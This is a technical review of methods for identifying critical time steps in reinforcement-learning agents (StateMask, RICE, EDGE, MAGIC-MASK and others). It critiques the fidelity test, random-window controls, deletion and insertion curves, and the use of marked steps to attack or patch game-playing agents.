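Among the ten tasks, the mean relative error is 3.3% for those where w is 0 and 7.1% for those where it is positive. This difference is consistent with the idea that rewarding the mask for randomising reduces the agent's return, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

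### Two perfect masks for the key and the door

Ruling out the trivial solution does not leave a single answer. In the key-and-door task, the agent needs only one of its two chances to take the key, so a mask can randomise the other one. Both of these masks preserve the return:

| Situation | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Randomise | Randomise |
| Step 2, key within reach | Keep | Randomise |
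| Step 3, key in hand | Randomise | Never reached |
| Step 3, no key | Never reached | Keep |
| Step 4, key in hand | Keep | Keep |
| Step 5 | Randomise | Randomise |
| Steps randomised | 3 | 3 |
| Return | 1 | 1 |

Mask A gives step 2 the highest possible score, and Mask B gives it the lowest. Both randomise three steps, so the sparsity term cannot separate them, and no mask can randomise four without losing the reward. A mask can also keep step 2 with probability q and then randomise step 3 only when the agent has the key. This mask is just as good as A or B, because it still randomises three steps on average and the agent still succeeds every time. Its score for step 2 is q, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

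Both extreme masks are consistent with the task. Mask B matches the zero score obtained by replacing single actions, and Mask A reflects the agent's need for the key.

In the recorded episode, the agent has the key at step 3, which never happens while Mask B is randomising step 2. Mask B's training therefore doesn't determine its output for this state, so the score depends on how the network happens to generalise. Mask B protects the agent's access to the key only when the agent reaches step 3 without it, and that situation is not in the recording, so the explanation could mark only the door.

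The tie would break if the random draw could also return the agent's own action. The agent would then get the key half the time when the mask randomises step 2. In those runs the mask could also randomise step 3, which would bring the average to 3.5 randomised steps, so Mask B's treatment of step 2 would be better. A small change to the replacement rule can therefore change whether taking the key counts as critical.

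Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds and reported the spread of the average fidelity. Masks from different seeds could have the same average fidelity and still mark different steps. Training several masks and comparing their scores on the same episode would show whether this happens. Steps that every mask keeps, like the door, are the safest to report.

### When helpful and harmful steps cancel

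StateMask's objective compares only total returns, so it may miss steps whose positive and negative effects offset each other within an episode. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work.

Suppose the key-and-door agent, which otherwise makes no mistakes, also starts with a coin worth 1 and throws it away at step 1, where the other action would have kept it. Its return is still 1, all of it from the door. Now suppose the mask randomises all five steps. The agent keeps the coin but fails to open the door, so its return is again 1. This mask meets the objective perfectly, and the sparsity term favours it over every other mask because it randomises the most steps. But it gives every step a score of zero, including the two that changed the return by 1 each.

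Because η is an average over episodes, gains in some episodes can also cancel losses in others. If random actions make an agent lose some games it would have won and win as many that it would have lost, η may not change. A small relative error therefore does not show that the masked agent would have had the same result in the episode under study.

### RICE drops the absolute value

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, use a mask to choose the states from which to retrain an agent that has stopped improving. The paper shares four authors with *StateMask* and replaces its training procedure with a simpler one, based on the assumption that

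E[A(s,a)] ≤ 0 in every state s, with a drawn at random.

If a random action is never better on average than following the agent's policy, the masked agent's expected return cannot exceed the original agent's.

The proof uses a standard identity for the difference between two policies' returns. If p(s) is the probability that the mask randomises state s, then

η(masked) − η(original) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[p(s) · E[A(s,a)]].

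The outer expectation is over the states that the masked agent visits, and the inner one is over random actions. Steps where the agent keeps its own action contribute nothing, because a policy's average advantage over itself is zero. The remaining terms are all zero or negative by assumption, so their sum is too.

Since the masked agent can never do better than the original, minimising the gap between their returns means maximising the masked agent's return, so the objective needs neither an absolute value nor λ. The identity also shows that, under the assumption, every term in the difference has the same sign, so the terms cannot cancel. If the total difference is zero, random actions must not lower the expected return in any state where the masked agent takes them.

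Maximising the return still allows the mask to keep every action, so Cheng and colleagues add a bonus for each randomised step. The mask's reward becomes

R′ = R + αm_t,

and ordinary PPO can train it. On eight tasks, this took 16.8% less time on average than StateMask with the same number of samples. For a driving simulation, the time fell from about 30.5 hours to 24.7. Most of the cost remains because both methods still have to play the episodes and train a network. The saving comes from no longer having to estimate the returns used to update λ.

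In the key-and-door task, the best masks under this objective randomise three steps for any α between 0 and 0.5, so Masks A and B still tie. Discounting would favour Mask B slightly, because one of its bonuses comes at step 2 instead of step 3.

The bonus makes RICE resemble the lazy MDPs of Jacq and colleagues. In a task of fixed length, adding α to the reward for every randomised step is equivalent to subtracting α for every kept one, which is like the lazy agent's penalty for taking control. But a lazy agent learns what to do when it takes control, whereas the mask can only let the target agent act at the steps it keeps.

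By the same comparison, a fully trained mask would randomise a step if the expected loss were smaller than α and keep it if the loss were larger, taking later bonuses into account. The scores would then be 0 or 1, except where the two choices tie. The theoretical part of *RICE* treats the mask's output as an approximation of Q(s,a) minus the mean Q-value of all actions, but a fully trained mask need not follow that difference. For example, the difference is zero at step 2 of the key-and-door task, but Mask A gives that step a score of 1.

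Cheng and colleagues give α, the bonus for each randomised step, as 0.01 in the text but as 0.0001 in the table of settings for all eight tasks. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent earns about 2,024. With α = 0.0001, randomising every step would add only 0.1. A random set of joint torques probably reduces the robot's reward by more than 0.0001 at almost any step, so the best mask would keep nearly every action, which is close to the trivial solution that the bonus is meant to prevent. But fidelity changed little when α varied from 0.0001 to 0.01, which suggests, as with w in StateMask, that the ranking of the steps does not depend much on the bonus.

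### Maximising the return for a poorly trained agent

Cheng and colleagues defend their assumption on the grounds that a trained agent should perform much better than a random one. But the assumption has to hold in every state, and an agent can be far better than random overall while choosing badly in a few states. In the coin example, a mask trained to maximise the agent's return randomises step 1, because that saves the coin, and keeps the agent's action at step 4, because that opens the door. It therefore treats step 4 as critical but not step 1, where the agent makes its only mistake.

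The *StateMask* paper had already tested almost the same design under the name PPOMask, which maximises the masked return and uses the earlier sparsity term in place of a bonus. The tests used poorly trained agents. For Pong, Connect 4 and Breakthrough, Cheng and colleagues took policies from halfway through training, and for Kick-And-Defend they chose the weakest of three available kickers. The relative errors were as follows:

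| Task | Original return | StateMask | PPOMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.18 | 2.57% | 3.86% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.09 | 5.34% | 7.53% |
| Connect 4 | 0.52 | 3.05% | 5.77% |
| Breakthrough | −0.39 | 12.89% | 28.57% |

PPOMask's larger errors are attributed to masked agents that played better than the originals, which cannot happen under RICE's assumption. PPOMask's explanations also had lower fidelity. The proposed reason is that it randomises the steps where the agent goes wrong, because this helps the agent win, and so fails to mark those steps as important.

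*RICE*, by contrast, reports fidelity comparable to StateMask's in all eight of its tasks. The two findings are compatible if random actions rarely helped the agents in *RICE*. That seems likely for a robot that has already learned to run, since random torques would usually make it stumble, but less likely for a half-trained Breakthrough player that loses more games than it wins. The identity above implies that if a masked agent clearly outperforms the original, the assumption must have failed somewhere. The assumption can also fail when the masked agent does no better, since losses at other steps could outweigh the gains.

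A mask trained to maximise the return can still give a bad decision a high importance score if a random action would have been worse on average. In one driving episode that ended in a collision, RICE's mask marked the moment when the car crossed two lanes into the path of another vehicle.

### Masks for several agents

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) applies the idea to teams. Its method, EMAI, keeps the target agents' policies fixed and trains a masking agent for each of them. At every time step, the masking agents output a probability of randomising each target agent's action, and a lower probability means that the agent matters more. The objective again compares the expected reward with and without masking, with the unmasked reward averaged over 500 games.

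EMAI's scores can show which player mattered at a given moment, as well as when the team's actions mattered. But the same kind of tie can arise. If either of two players could block a shot, a mask can randomise either player's actions as long as it leaves the other's alone, and the objective does not determine which player gets the credit.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) also gives each agent its own mask network, but departs further from StateMask. The network outputs a number m between 0 and 1. The agent follows its policy if m is above a threshold τ, set to 0.5, and otherwise acts at random. A high output therefore means the agent keeps its action, which is the opposite of StateMask's convention.

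The stated objective is still to minimise the difference between the masked and unmasked rewards. Because the keep-or-randomise decision is not differentiable, Maliha and Hougen replace this objective with the loss

(E[m] − τ)²,

which only pushes the average output towards 0.5. In the key-and-door task, a mask that outputs exactly 0.5 at every step has a loss of zero, yet it randomises all five actions and the agent fails. Any connection between the mask and the reward has to come from other terms. The algorithm adds terms for preserving the reward and for Kullback–Leibler divergence, while an appendix describes a joint objective with a fidelity term and explains that the experiments used the divergence only as a diagnostic.

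MAGIC-MASK also trains the policy and the mask together, so there is no fixed target agent to explain. The explanation's settings affect what the agent learns. In Connect 4, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced the agent's final reward from 40.2 to 31.7. Maliha and Hougen acknowledge this and describe their method as part of training rather than a post-hoc explanation.

The agents share information about states so that they do not all explore the same ones. According to the main text, they broadcast the states where they acted at random, which should be the unimportant ones. An appendix instead describes a shared buffer of critical states, where the mask's output exceeds τ. Without sharing, the final reward in Connect 4 fell to 32.1.

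MAGIC-MASK does best on every reported measure, but the results are hard to interpret. Its final reward is higher than that of StateMask, EDGE and the other baselines. Those baselines are meant to explain a finished agent without changing it, so a difference in reward reflects how the agents were trained rather than how good the explanations are. The reported divergence for each baseline is also identical in all four tasks, which is surprising because the tasks are so different. For StateMask, for example, it is 0.12 in Connect 4, Pong, DouDizhu and highway driving.

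Another measure is the loss of reward when the agent acts at random at the marked steps. The loss was 15% to 16% for MAGIC-MASK and about 12% for StateMask. Maliha and Hougen write that a larger loss indicates a better explanation, but then say MAGIC-MASK has the smallest degradation. In a football simulation with three attackers, the reward fell by 3.25 for MAGIC-MASK and by 2.00 for EMAI. Since MAGIC-MASK trains its own players, part of that difference may come from the players rather than the choice of steps.

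## The fidelity test and what it measures

Guo and colleagues proposed the fidelity test alongside EDGE, as a way to compare it with other methods. The test makes the agent act at random during the time steps that a method marks as critical, measures how much the final reward changes, and produces a fidelity score. Later papers, including those on StateMask and RICE, adopted the test with some changes. Much of the evidence that one method is more faithful than another comes from this test.

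### From marked steps to a score

Guo and colleagues point out that editing the actions in a recording would not be realistic, because a changed action also changes the states and actions that follow. Their test therefore plays the rest of the episode again:

1. Rank the steps of a recorded episode by importance score and keep the top K.
2. Find the longest unbroken run of steps among them and note its length, l.
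3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
4. Take random actions for l steps.
5. Let the agent's policy finish the episode, and record the difference d between the new final reward and the original one.

If the policy network has a memory, it still receives the observations during step 4, so that its memory has no gap. In the form that StateMask uses, the score is

log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / T),

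where d_max is the largest reward change possible in the game and T is the length of the episode. The first term rewards a large change, and the second rewards a short run.

For the key-and-door episode, T is 5 and d_max is 1. With natural logarithms and the other action as the replacement, the scores are as follows:

| Marked steps | Length of run | Change in reward | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
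| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Undefined |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0 or 1 | Undefined or 1.61 |
| All five | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Marking step 2 alone gives no score because the agent takes the key at step 3 instead, and the score would then require the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Marking the key and the door, as most people would, produces two runs of equal length, and the score depends on which run the test happens to use.

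The two logarithms combine into the logarithm of a ratio, the share of the possible reward change divided by the share of the episode that was randomised. The score measures change per randomised step, not total change. In a five-step episode, a one-step run with d = 0.3 scores 0.41, while a two-step run with d = 0.5 scores only 0.22, although it changes the reward more. Without this penalty for length, a method could do well by marking the whole episode. But the penalty is based on the assumption that damage should grow in proportion to length, and an agent that easily recovers from one bad action may not recover from ten.

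### Why scores from different papers may not be comparable

In EDGE, the formula has the opposite sign, so a low score means high fidelity and the door step would score −1.61. Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign for StateMask to make the results easier to read.

The rule for choosing the steps also varies. The main text of *StateMask* describes a run of steps containing as many critical steps as possible, but its supplement describes the longest unbroken run among the top K. *RICE* slides a fixed-width window along the episode and chooses the position with the highest average importance.

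The longest-run rule favours methods whose marked steps are scattered. If a method marks 20 of 200 steps and they form a single block, its score cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30, even if randomising the block always loses the game. If a method marks 20 steps at random, the longest run will usually be two steps. Randomising those two steps has to change the result in only 10% of games to match the score of 2.30, if the changes are averaged before taking the logarithm. A window of fixed width removes this advantage because the length term is then the same for every method, so scores differ only through d.

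The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the logarithm. In a game that ends in a win or a loss, randomising a run either changes the result or leaves d at zero. Cheng and colleagues describe averaging the *StateMask* score over 500 episodes, but a single episode with d = 0 would make that average minus infinity. The formula has no rule for this case. An investigator could average |d| over the episodes before taking the logarithm, or replace each zero with a small number.

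These two solutions can rank methods differently. Suppose the earlier values of 0.3 and 0.5 are the shares of five-step episodes in which the result changes. Averaging first gives 0.41 for the one-step run and 0.22 for the two-step run. Scoring each episode separately, with 0.001 in place of zero, gives −3.23 and −2.54, so the two-step run now scores higher.

Scores for different tasks are also on different scales. The final reward in You-Shall-Not-Pass is −1 or 1, so d_max is 2, while the reward in Pendulum ranges from −1,200 to 0. The number of actions disturbed at the same K can vary widely too. In *RICE*, 10% of an episode is one action in the malware task, which has at most 10 steps, and 100 actions in HalfCheetah.

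*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a faithfulness measure in terms of three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the assessments. It shows that three existing measures can rank explanations differently. The versions of the fidelity score differ at least in which comparisons they make, so a ranking under one version may not hold under another.

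Some papers use "fidelity" to mean something else. In *xSRL* (2024), action fidelity is the share of the agent's actions that the explanation reproduces. Maliha and Hougen use the term for how similarly several agents behave when they share a mask. Neither definition measures whether the marked steps affect the return.

### The published results

Guo and colleagues' main comparison covers Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend. EDGE had the best score in each game at every K they tried. Attention and rationale nets did not consistently beat RUDDER or gradient saliency. The paper charts the means and standard errors of these scores but does not give the underlying numbers.

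The *StateMask* evaluation is larger. Cheng and colleagues scored 500 episodes for each of ten agents, with K set to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps, and repeated everything with three random seeds. StateMask scored higher than EDGE, Value-max and LazyMDP in all ten tasks and at every K. Its lead over EDGE was especially clear in DouDizhu and StarCraft II. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that EDGE handles long episodes poorly. StateMask also came first on the four poorly trained agents described earlier. These fidelity scores also appear only in charts.

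Winning every comparison in ten such different tasks is unlikely to be luck. But without the numbers, readers can't easily judge how large the differences are or recalculate them under another version of the score. Neither evaluation includes a method that marks steps at random, so readers can't tell how much of each score comes from the random actions.

*RICE* added a comparison with random selection, which its mask and StateMask's both beat on all eight tasks. This is better evidence that the masks find steps that matter, although the results are again shown in a chart.

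One result from Maliha and Hougen favors EDGE over StateMask. When they measured the loss of reward without dividing by length, the loss in Pong and highway driving was 13% for EDGE and 12% for StateMask. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and their comparison has the problems described earlier, but it suggests that StateMask's lead over EDGE may depend on how the test is set up.

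### What the test leaves out

The test discards every marked step outside the chosen run. A Pong explanation might mark several moments when the ball approaches the agent's paddle, and the test would use only the longest, which could be the approach where the ball was slowest. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest testing several runs.

Starting with one run makes sense, though, because the ball may be somewhere else after the first random actions, so a step marked later in the recording may no longer be a moment when the ball reaches the paddle. Testing each run separately, from the original recording, would avoid this problem but would still miss runs that matter only in combination.

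The absolute value of d does not show whether the random actions helped or harmed the agent. Removing the absolute value would not solve the problem, because an explanation of a lost game should be able to mark a mistake, and replacing that mistake with a random action can improve the result. In a game with only wins and losses, reporting won and lost episodes separately would recover this information, because the original result fixes the direction of any change. Where rewards vary more finely, a paper could report the average signed value of d beside the score.

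Separating the two groups would also show how well the test works for failures. Random actions seldom turn a loss into a win, though they can easily do the reverse. Suppose the StarCraft II agent, which has 165 actions to choose from, lost because of one bad choice, and only one other action would have saved it. A random choice would pick that action less than 1% of the time, so in almost every run a correct explanation of the loss would score no better than a wrong one. For agents that usually win, most of the evidence comes from explanations of wins.

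Choosing random actions requires no knowledge of the right one, and it applies the same disturbance to every method in a comparison. But the score depends on how the actions are drawn. If the draw can return the agent's own action, randomising step 4 of the key-and-door task makes the agent fail only half the time, and the score, with d averaged first, falls from 1.61 to 0.92. Randomising steps 2 and 3 together in the same way makes the agent fail a quarter of the time, and the score falls from 0.92 to −0.47.

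A different kind of disturbance, such as the worst-case small errors that Ciftci and colleagues use, could change the ranking more. A step that requires precise movement could score highly in a test that uses these errors, even if a random action at another step would do more damage.

### When the test resembles the training

StateMask learns by randomising actions, as the fidelity test does. This gives StateMask an advantage on the test over methods such as EDGE, which learns only to predict the return.

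Researchers studying feature saliency have rejected a test because of a similar overlap. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) evaluates methods that alter parts of the screen to see how the agent's output changes. It does not use the deletion metric, which also removes parts of the screen, because the metric is too similar to how those methods create their saliency maps.

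In StateMask's defence, the mask is not trained on the test itself. It learns to randomise unimportant steps, while the test randomises the steps that seem most important and measures how much the outcome changes. A mask could do well at the first task and badly at the second. Testing whether a random action changes the outcome is also reasonable if that is what "critical" means.

The test cannot settle whether "critical" should be defined by the effect of random actions. StateMask's higher score is evidence that it estimates that effect better than EDGE does, but not that EDGE's scores predict the return poorly. The test would be less similar to StateMask's training if it replaced the agent's actions with its previous action, or with a weaker agent's actions, instead of random ones.

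Testing every possible window of steps could also show how close each method comes to finding the largest change in reward. Cheng and colleagues write that randomising truly critical steps should change the reward more than randomising any other window of the same length, but they compare only the windows chosen by the four methods. A 200-step episode has 181 possible windows of 20 steps, so testing each once in 500 episodes would take 90,500 runs, which is feasible in a fast simulator.

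### Changes that would have happened anyway

In a task that involves chance, the result can change even without random actions. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games and the chosen window has no effect. If the rest of the game is as uncertain as a whole game, the new result will differ from the recorded one 18% of the time. Wins can become losses and losses can become wins, but these differences do not cancel when their absolute values are averaged. For a two-step window in a 200-step episode, averaging |d| before computing the score gives 2.89, which is higher than 2.30, the maximum for a 20-step block.

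This is an extreme case, and the problem doesn't arise when both the game and the policy are deterministic. If either is random, starting the window earlier means replaying more of the game, which tends to favor methods that mark early steps. An investigator can correct for this by replaying the episode to the same point, letting the agent act normally from there, and measuring how often the result still changes.

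*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) includes this kind of control in a study of a language-model agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The study reruns the agent's original action, rather than relying on its recorded result, and compares its success rate with those of four alternative actions. It does this at 172 steps, with two independent sets of 16 runs per action, for a total of 27,520 runs.

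The two sets agreed only partly. Their measured effects had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings of the steps had a correlation of 0.33. Within individual episodes, the median rank correlation was 0.60, though ties made the correlation impossible to compute for 14 of the 43 episodes. When the first set used a single run per action and the second used 16, both overall correlations fell to 0.24.

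The fidelity test, as Guo and colleagues define it, plays one altered run per episode. That can be enough to compare methods, because averaging over 500 episodes removes much of the noise. But a single run gives very little evidence about whether the explanation of a particular episode is right, which someone investigating a single failure needs to know.

### Random windows of equal length

The simplest control repeats the test on a randomly placed window of the same length. This separates the effect of choosing those particular steps from the general effect of making the agent act at random. The control matters because most methods in Yu and colleagues' comparison did worse than random choice on one task.

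*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar control in six environments. In Sumo-Human, a wrestling game, the agent failed 65% of the time when it followed its policy throughout. Random actions at randomly chosen states raised the failure rate to 68%, and the same number of random actions at states marked as critical raised it to 88%. The method for selecting states accounts for about 20 points of the 23-percentage-point increase.

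For teams of agents, *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* builds a random comparison into the score itself:

|R_e − R_o| / |R_r − R_o|.

R_o is the original reward, R_e is the reward when the agent marked at each step acts at random, and R_r is the reward from a random baseline. The paper reports that some of the methods it compared chose agents no better than random selection would, or worse.

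The random window should match the original in length and approximate position. Matching K alone is not enough. Shuffling the importance scores, for example, keeps K the same but breaks up the runs, so the longest-run rule would choose a much shorter window. Position matters because a later window leaves the agent less time to recover and leaves less time for chance to affect the game. Drawing many random windows per episode is better than drawing one.

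Comparisons with random choice are most informative when K is small. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), which is not about reinforcement learning, changing one feature selected by an explanation had 23.8 times the effect of changing one random feature. With 20 features, the ratio fell to 12.2. The paper attributes the drop to random sets including an important feature by chance.

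The same happens with time steps. If a single step in the middle of a 200-step episode decides the result, a random window of 20 steps includes it 11% of the time, and a window of 80 steps (K = 40%) includes it 66% of the time. With the longer window, even a perfect method could beat random choice by a factor of only about 1.5.

Zhang also used random positions as a control when trying to rescue 30 failed episodes. In each episode, Zhang used a score to pick one of four positions, and a first set of runs to find the most successful alternative action there. A second set of runs then measured how often that action succeeded. At the positions where the model was least confident, the new action succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action did. But it beat the same procedure at random positions by only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Trying other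 actions helped, but the benefit of choosing the position by its score remained uncertain. Zhang used only one random position per episode, so the control is somewhat noisy.

### Deletion and insertion curves

An investigator can also test the whole ranking rather than a single window. The method comes from image classification, and *Poly-CAM* (2022) defines its two forms. A deletion curve shows how quickly the model's confidence falls as pixels are removed, starting with the most important. An insertion curve shows how quickly confidence rises as pixels are added to a baseline image in the same order. The area under each curve is its score, and *Poly-CAM* also subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number.

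For time steps, a deletion test randomises more and more of the top-ranked actions, and an insertion test starts with every action replaced and then gives steps back to the policy. Pouget and colleagues' test, which restores the policy in the top-ranked states, is a form of insertion. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related check that alters the non-critical steps, which should change the agent's performance little.

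The key-and-door task shows why both curves are useful. Each row of the table gives the returns after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps of the ranking.

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3, 1, 5 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Both rankings put the door first, so deletion gives them the same result. Insertion distinguishes them because the agent needs at least one chance to take the key. The average return along the insertion curve is 0.67 for the ranking that puts step 2 second and 0.33 for the other. The ordinary fidelity test with K = 1 gives both rankings a score of 1.61.

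In longer tasks, insertion has the same drawback as Shapley values, because much of the curve comes from states unlike those the agent saw in training. *Poly-CAM* warns of a similar problem with images, where removing pixels can create unusual inputs. It uses blurring as a partial remedy, and the closest equivalent for an agent may be replacing random actions with those of a weaker policy. The curves also require a rule for when the episode leaves its recorded path. Methods that score states can score the new ones, but a fixed ranking of time steps cannot adapt.

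### Randomising the agent's weights

A high fidelity score could come from general features of the task rather than from what the agent has learned. In Pong, for instance, a method that always marks the moments when the ball is near the paddle might score high for many agents.

The weight-randomisation check compares explanations before and after randomising the model's weights (*Evaluating Explainability*, 2025). If the explanations stay the same, they do not depend on what the model learned. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applied the check to 1,000 states from each game. For each pair of maps, it also compared one with an inverted version of the other, so that reversed signs would not make similar maps look different.

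Guo and colleagues chose their saliency baselines partly because those methods had passed such checks in earlier research. This is a reason to prefer them to other saliency methods, but it does not show that the methods' scores for time steps depend on the agent being explained. An investigator could test this by randomising the agent's weights, computing new scores for the same recorded states, and comparing the two rankings. A method that trains a mask or a return predictor would have to train a new one for the randomised agent.

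Suppose the randomised agent in the key-and-door task chooses each of the two actions half the time. If its choice is always replaced with the other action, each action still occurs half the time, so the average effect of a replacement at step 4 falls from 1 to 0. A model that predicts the return could still give step 4 a high weight, because opening the door determines whether any agent succeeds. The unchanged score would be correct as a prediction, but it would not explain what is particular to the trained agent.

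Passing the randomisation check is only weak evidence that a method identifies critical steps. Randomising a value network changes V at every state, so ranking steps by V will usually pass, even though V is a poor guide to where the agent's actions matter. The check is most useful for catching methods that mark the same positions whatever the agent does.

### Newer benchmarks

The benchmark in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) avoids random actions by testing whether an explanation helps to predict the agent's behaviour. It has 41 scenarios, each with a trained model, a state and a user's question. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions of what the agent would do if the state changed in a particular way. The benchmark then makes each change, runs the policy, and counts the correct predictions.

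This works for explanations written in ordinary language, which the fidelity test cannot score. However, the result depends partly on the language model that interprets the explanation. The paper advises using the scores to compare methods under the same evaluator, and notes that a score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of an explanation's statements are true. Because the benchmark concerns the agent's next action, an explanation could score well without identifying the steps that determined the return.

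Zhang's study is more relevant to critical time steps because it compares scores with the measured effects of changing an action. Using earlier data with three runs per action, it tested a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step as harmful, neutral or helpful. The model's judgments had a median rank correlation of 0.11 with the measured effects, which is low but statistically distinguishable from zero. A score based on how likely the action looks once the outcome is known had a median correlation of 0.02, too low to distinguish from zero. These figures come from one agent in one simulated environment, and the study does not include EDGE, StateMask or RICE.

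## Attacking and retraining the agent at the marked steps

The papers on EDGE, StateMask and RICE also judge explanations by how useful they are for attacking and repairing agents. If an agent wins because of its actions at a few steps, forcing different actions there should make it lose. Changing its behaviour at the few steps that cause a loss should help it win. A method that finds the right steps should therefore allow stronger attacks and better repairs.

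As with the fidelity test, the results should be compared with those of the same attack or retraining at other steps, because random actions at any step harm most good agents and more training from any step improves most unfinished ones.

### Attacks at 30 fixed steps

Guo and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes that the target agent had won, explained each one, and picked the 30 step numbers most often marked as critical. They then made the agent act at random at those steps in 500 new games. Unlike the fidelity test, which replays the episode a method has explained, this attack has to work in games the method has never processed. The table shows the change in win rate in percentage points, with the spread over three random seeds in brackets.

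| Method | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | −65.5 (2.9) | −35.1 (2.3) | −43.5 (4.0) |
| Gradient saliency | −30.3 (0.5) | −29.3 (3.7) | −37.9 (6.3) |
| Rationale net | −29.2 (4.2) | −30.0 (1.6) | −7.1 (2.5) |
| Attention | −25.3 (1.8) | −33.9 (5.8) | −41.2 (4.7) |
| RUDDER | −19.9 (4.4) | −32.5 (4.7) | −21.8 (3.7) |

EDGE has a large lead in Pong. In the other two games it beats attention by only one or two points, which is less than the spread between seeds.

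Using the same step numbers in every episode also suits EDGE, whose main version gives each step number one weight for all episodes. The attention and saliency scores vary from episode to episode, so a list of common steps may leave out many of the steps that scored high in a particular episode.

### Attacks on a share of the steps

In the *StateMask* paper, Cheng and colleagues attacked 10%, 20% and 30% of the steps in all ten of their tasks. These are some of the drops in win rate, again in percentage points:

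| Game | Steps attacked | EDGE | Value-max | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Pong | 30% | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10% | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| StarCraft II | 10% | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| StarCraft II | 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Breakthrough | 10% | 6.5 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
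| Breakthrough | 30% | 26.3 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 98.3 |

StateMask has the largest drop in every task at 10%. At 30%, all four methods tie in StarCraft II, with no variation between seeds. This is probably because the agent's win rate had fallen to zero, so the tie doesn't show that the four explanations are equally good. The drop also seems to reach its limit in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where StateMask's grows by only 0.3 points between 20% and 30%.

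The attacks on 10% of the steps therefore separate the methods better. Even in these attacks, the 13-point difference between EDGE and StateMask in StarCraft II could be due to chance, because EDGE's drop has a standard deviation of 14 points and StateMask's has one of 7. StateMask's clearest win is in Breakthrough, where its drop is more than four times as large as any other method's.

Neither the main EDGE results nor the attack tables for StateMask include an attack at randomly chosen steps. The *RICE* paper has a random baseline in its fidelity test but reports no attacks. In Pong, Value-max is a partial substitute for a random attack. Random actions at the 10% of steps it selects barely hurt the agent, so StateMask's 85-point drop must come mostly from its choice of steps. But Value-max may select unusually harmless moments, such as those after the ball has passed the opponent, and a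 random choice would probably do more damage. In StarCraft II, the agent loses at least 70 points under every method, and attacks at random steps might do the same.

The results for EDGE also differ between the two papers, though only slightly in Pong, where the drops are 65.5 and 63.0 points. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, Guo and colleagues report a drop of 35 points, while Cheng and colleagues report 2.6 points with 10% of the steps attacked and 11.7 with 30%. The two papers may have attacked different numbers of steps and used different agents, but whether StateMask has a large lead over EDGE in this game depends on which figure is right.

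These attacks use the same disturbance as the fidelity test, so StateMask again benefits from having trained on random actions. EDGE's attack also uses only explanations of wins, so repairs are a better test of whether a method can explain failures.

### Patching the agent with a look-up table

To repair an agent, Guo and colleagues replayed games it had lost. They replayed each game ten times, with the agent taking random actions at the five most critical consecutive steps. When a replay ended in a win, they stored those random actions in a table with the states in which the agent had taken them. The patched agent takes the stored action when it reaches a state in the table and otherwise follows its own policy.

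Using EDGE's critical steps raised the win rate by 2.8 points in Pong, 2.9 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.2 in Kick-And-Defend. Rationale nets matched EDGE in Kick-And-Defend but lowered the win rate in Pong by 3.7 points. Guo and colleagues attribute such losses to false positives, in which the table overrides a good action.

The search can produce false positives even when it succeeds. Suppose the key-and-door agent always fails to open the door but otherwise acts correctly. A replay with five random actions succeeds with probability 3/8, so ten replays will almost certainly include a win. But in a third of the winning replays, the agent leaves the key at step 2 and takes it at step 3. The table would store this delay along with the correct action at the door, and the patched agent would needlessly give up its second chance at the key.

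The gains are also small relative to the noise expected in tests of 500 games. If an agent wins half its games, the difference in win rate between two independent tests of that size has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The reported spreads are much smaller, so the games before and after patching may have shared random seeds.

Cheng and colleagues reran this repair on two games with four explanation methods. In Kick-And-Defend, none of them changed the win rate. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, Value-max raised it by 0.75 points, StateMask and the lazy gap each raised it by 0.25, and EDGE did not raise it. The method with the most faithful explanations in the paper's own test therefore did not produce the best patch.

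A likely reason is that the table hardly ever applied. In games with continuous states, Guo and colleagues treat two states as the same only if their total difference across all coordinates is below 0.0001. An observation in these two games has 380 numbers, and in Kick-And-Defend the kicker, the defender and the ball start in random places. A new game would almost never reach a state that close to a stored one, even if the explanation had located the mistake well.

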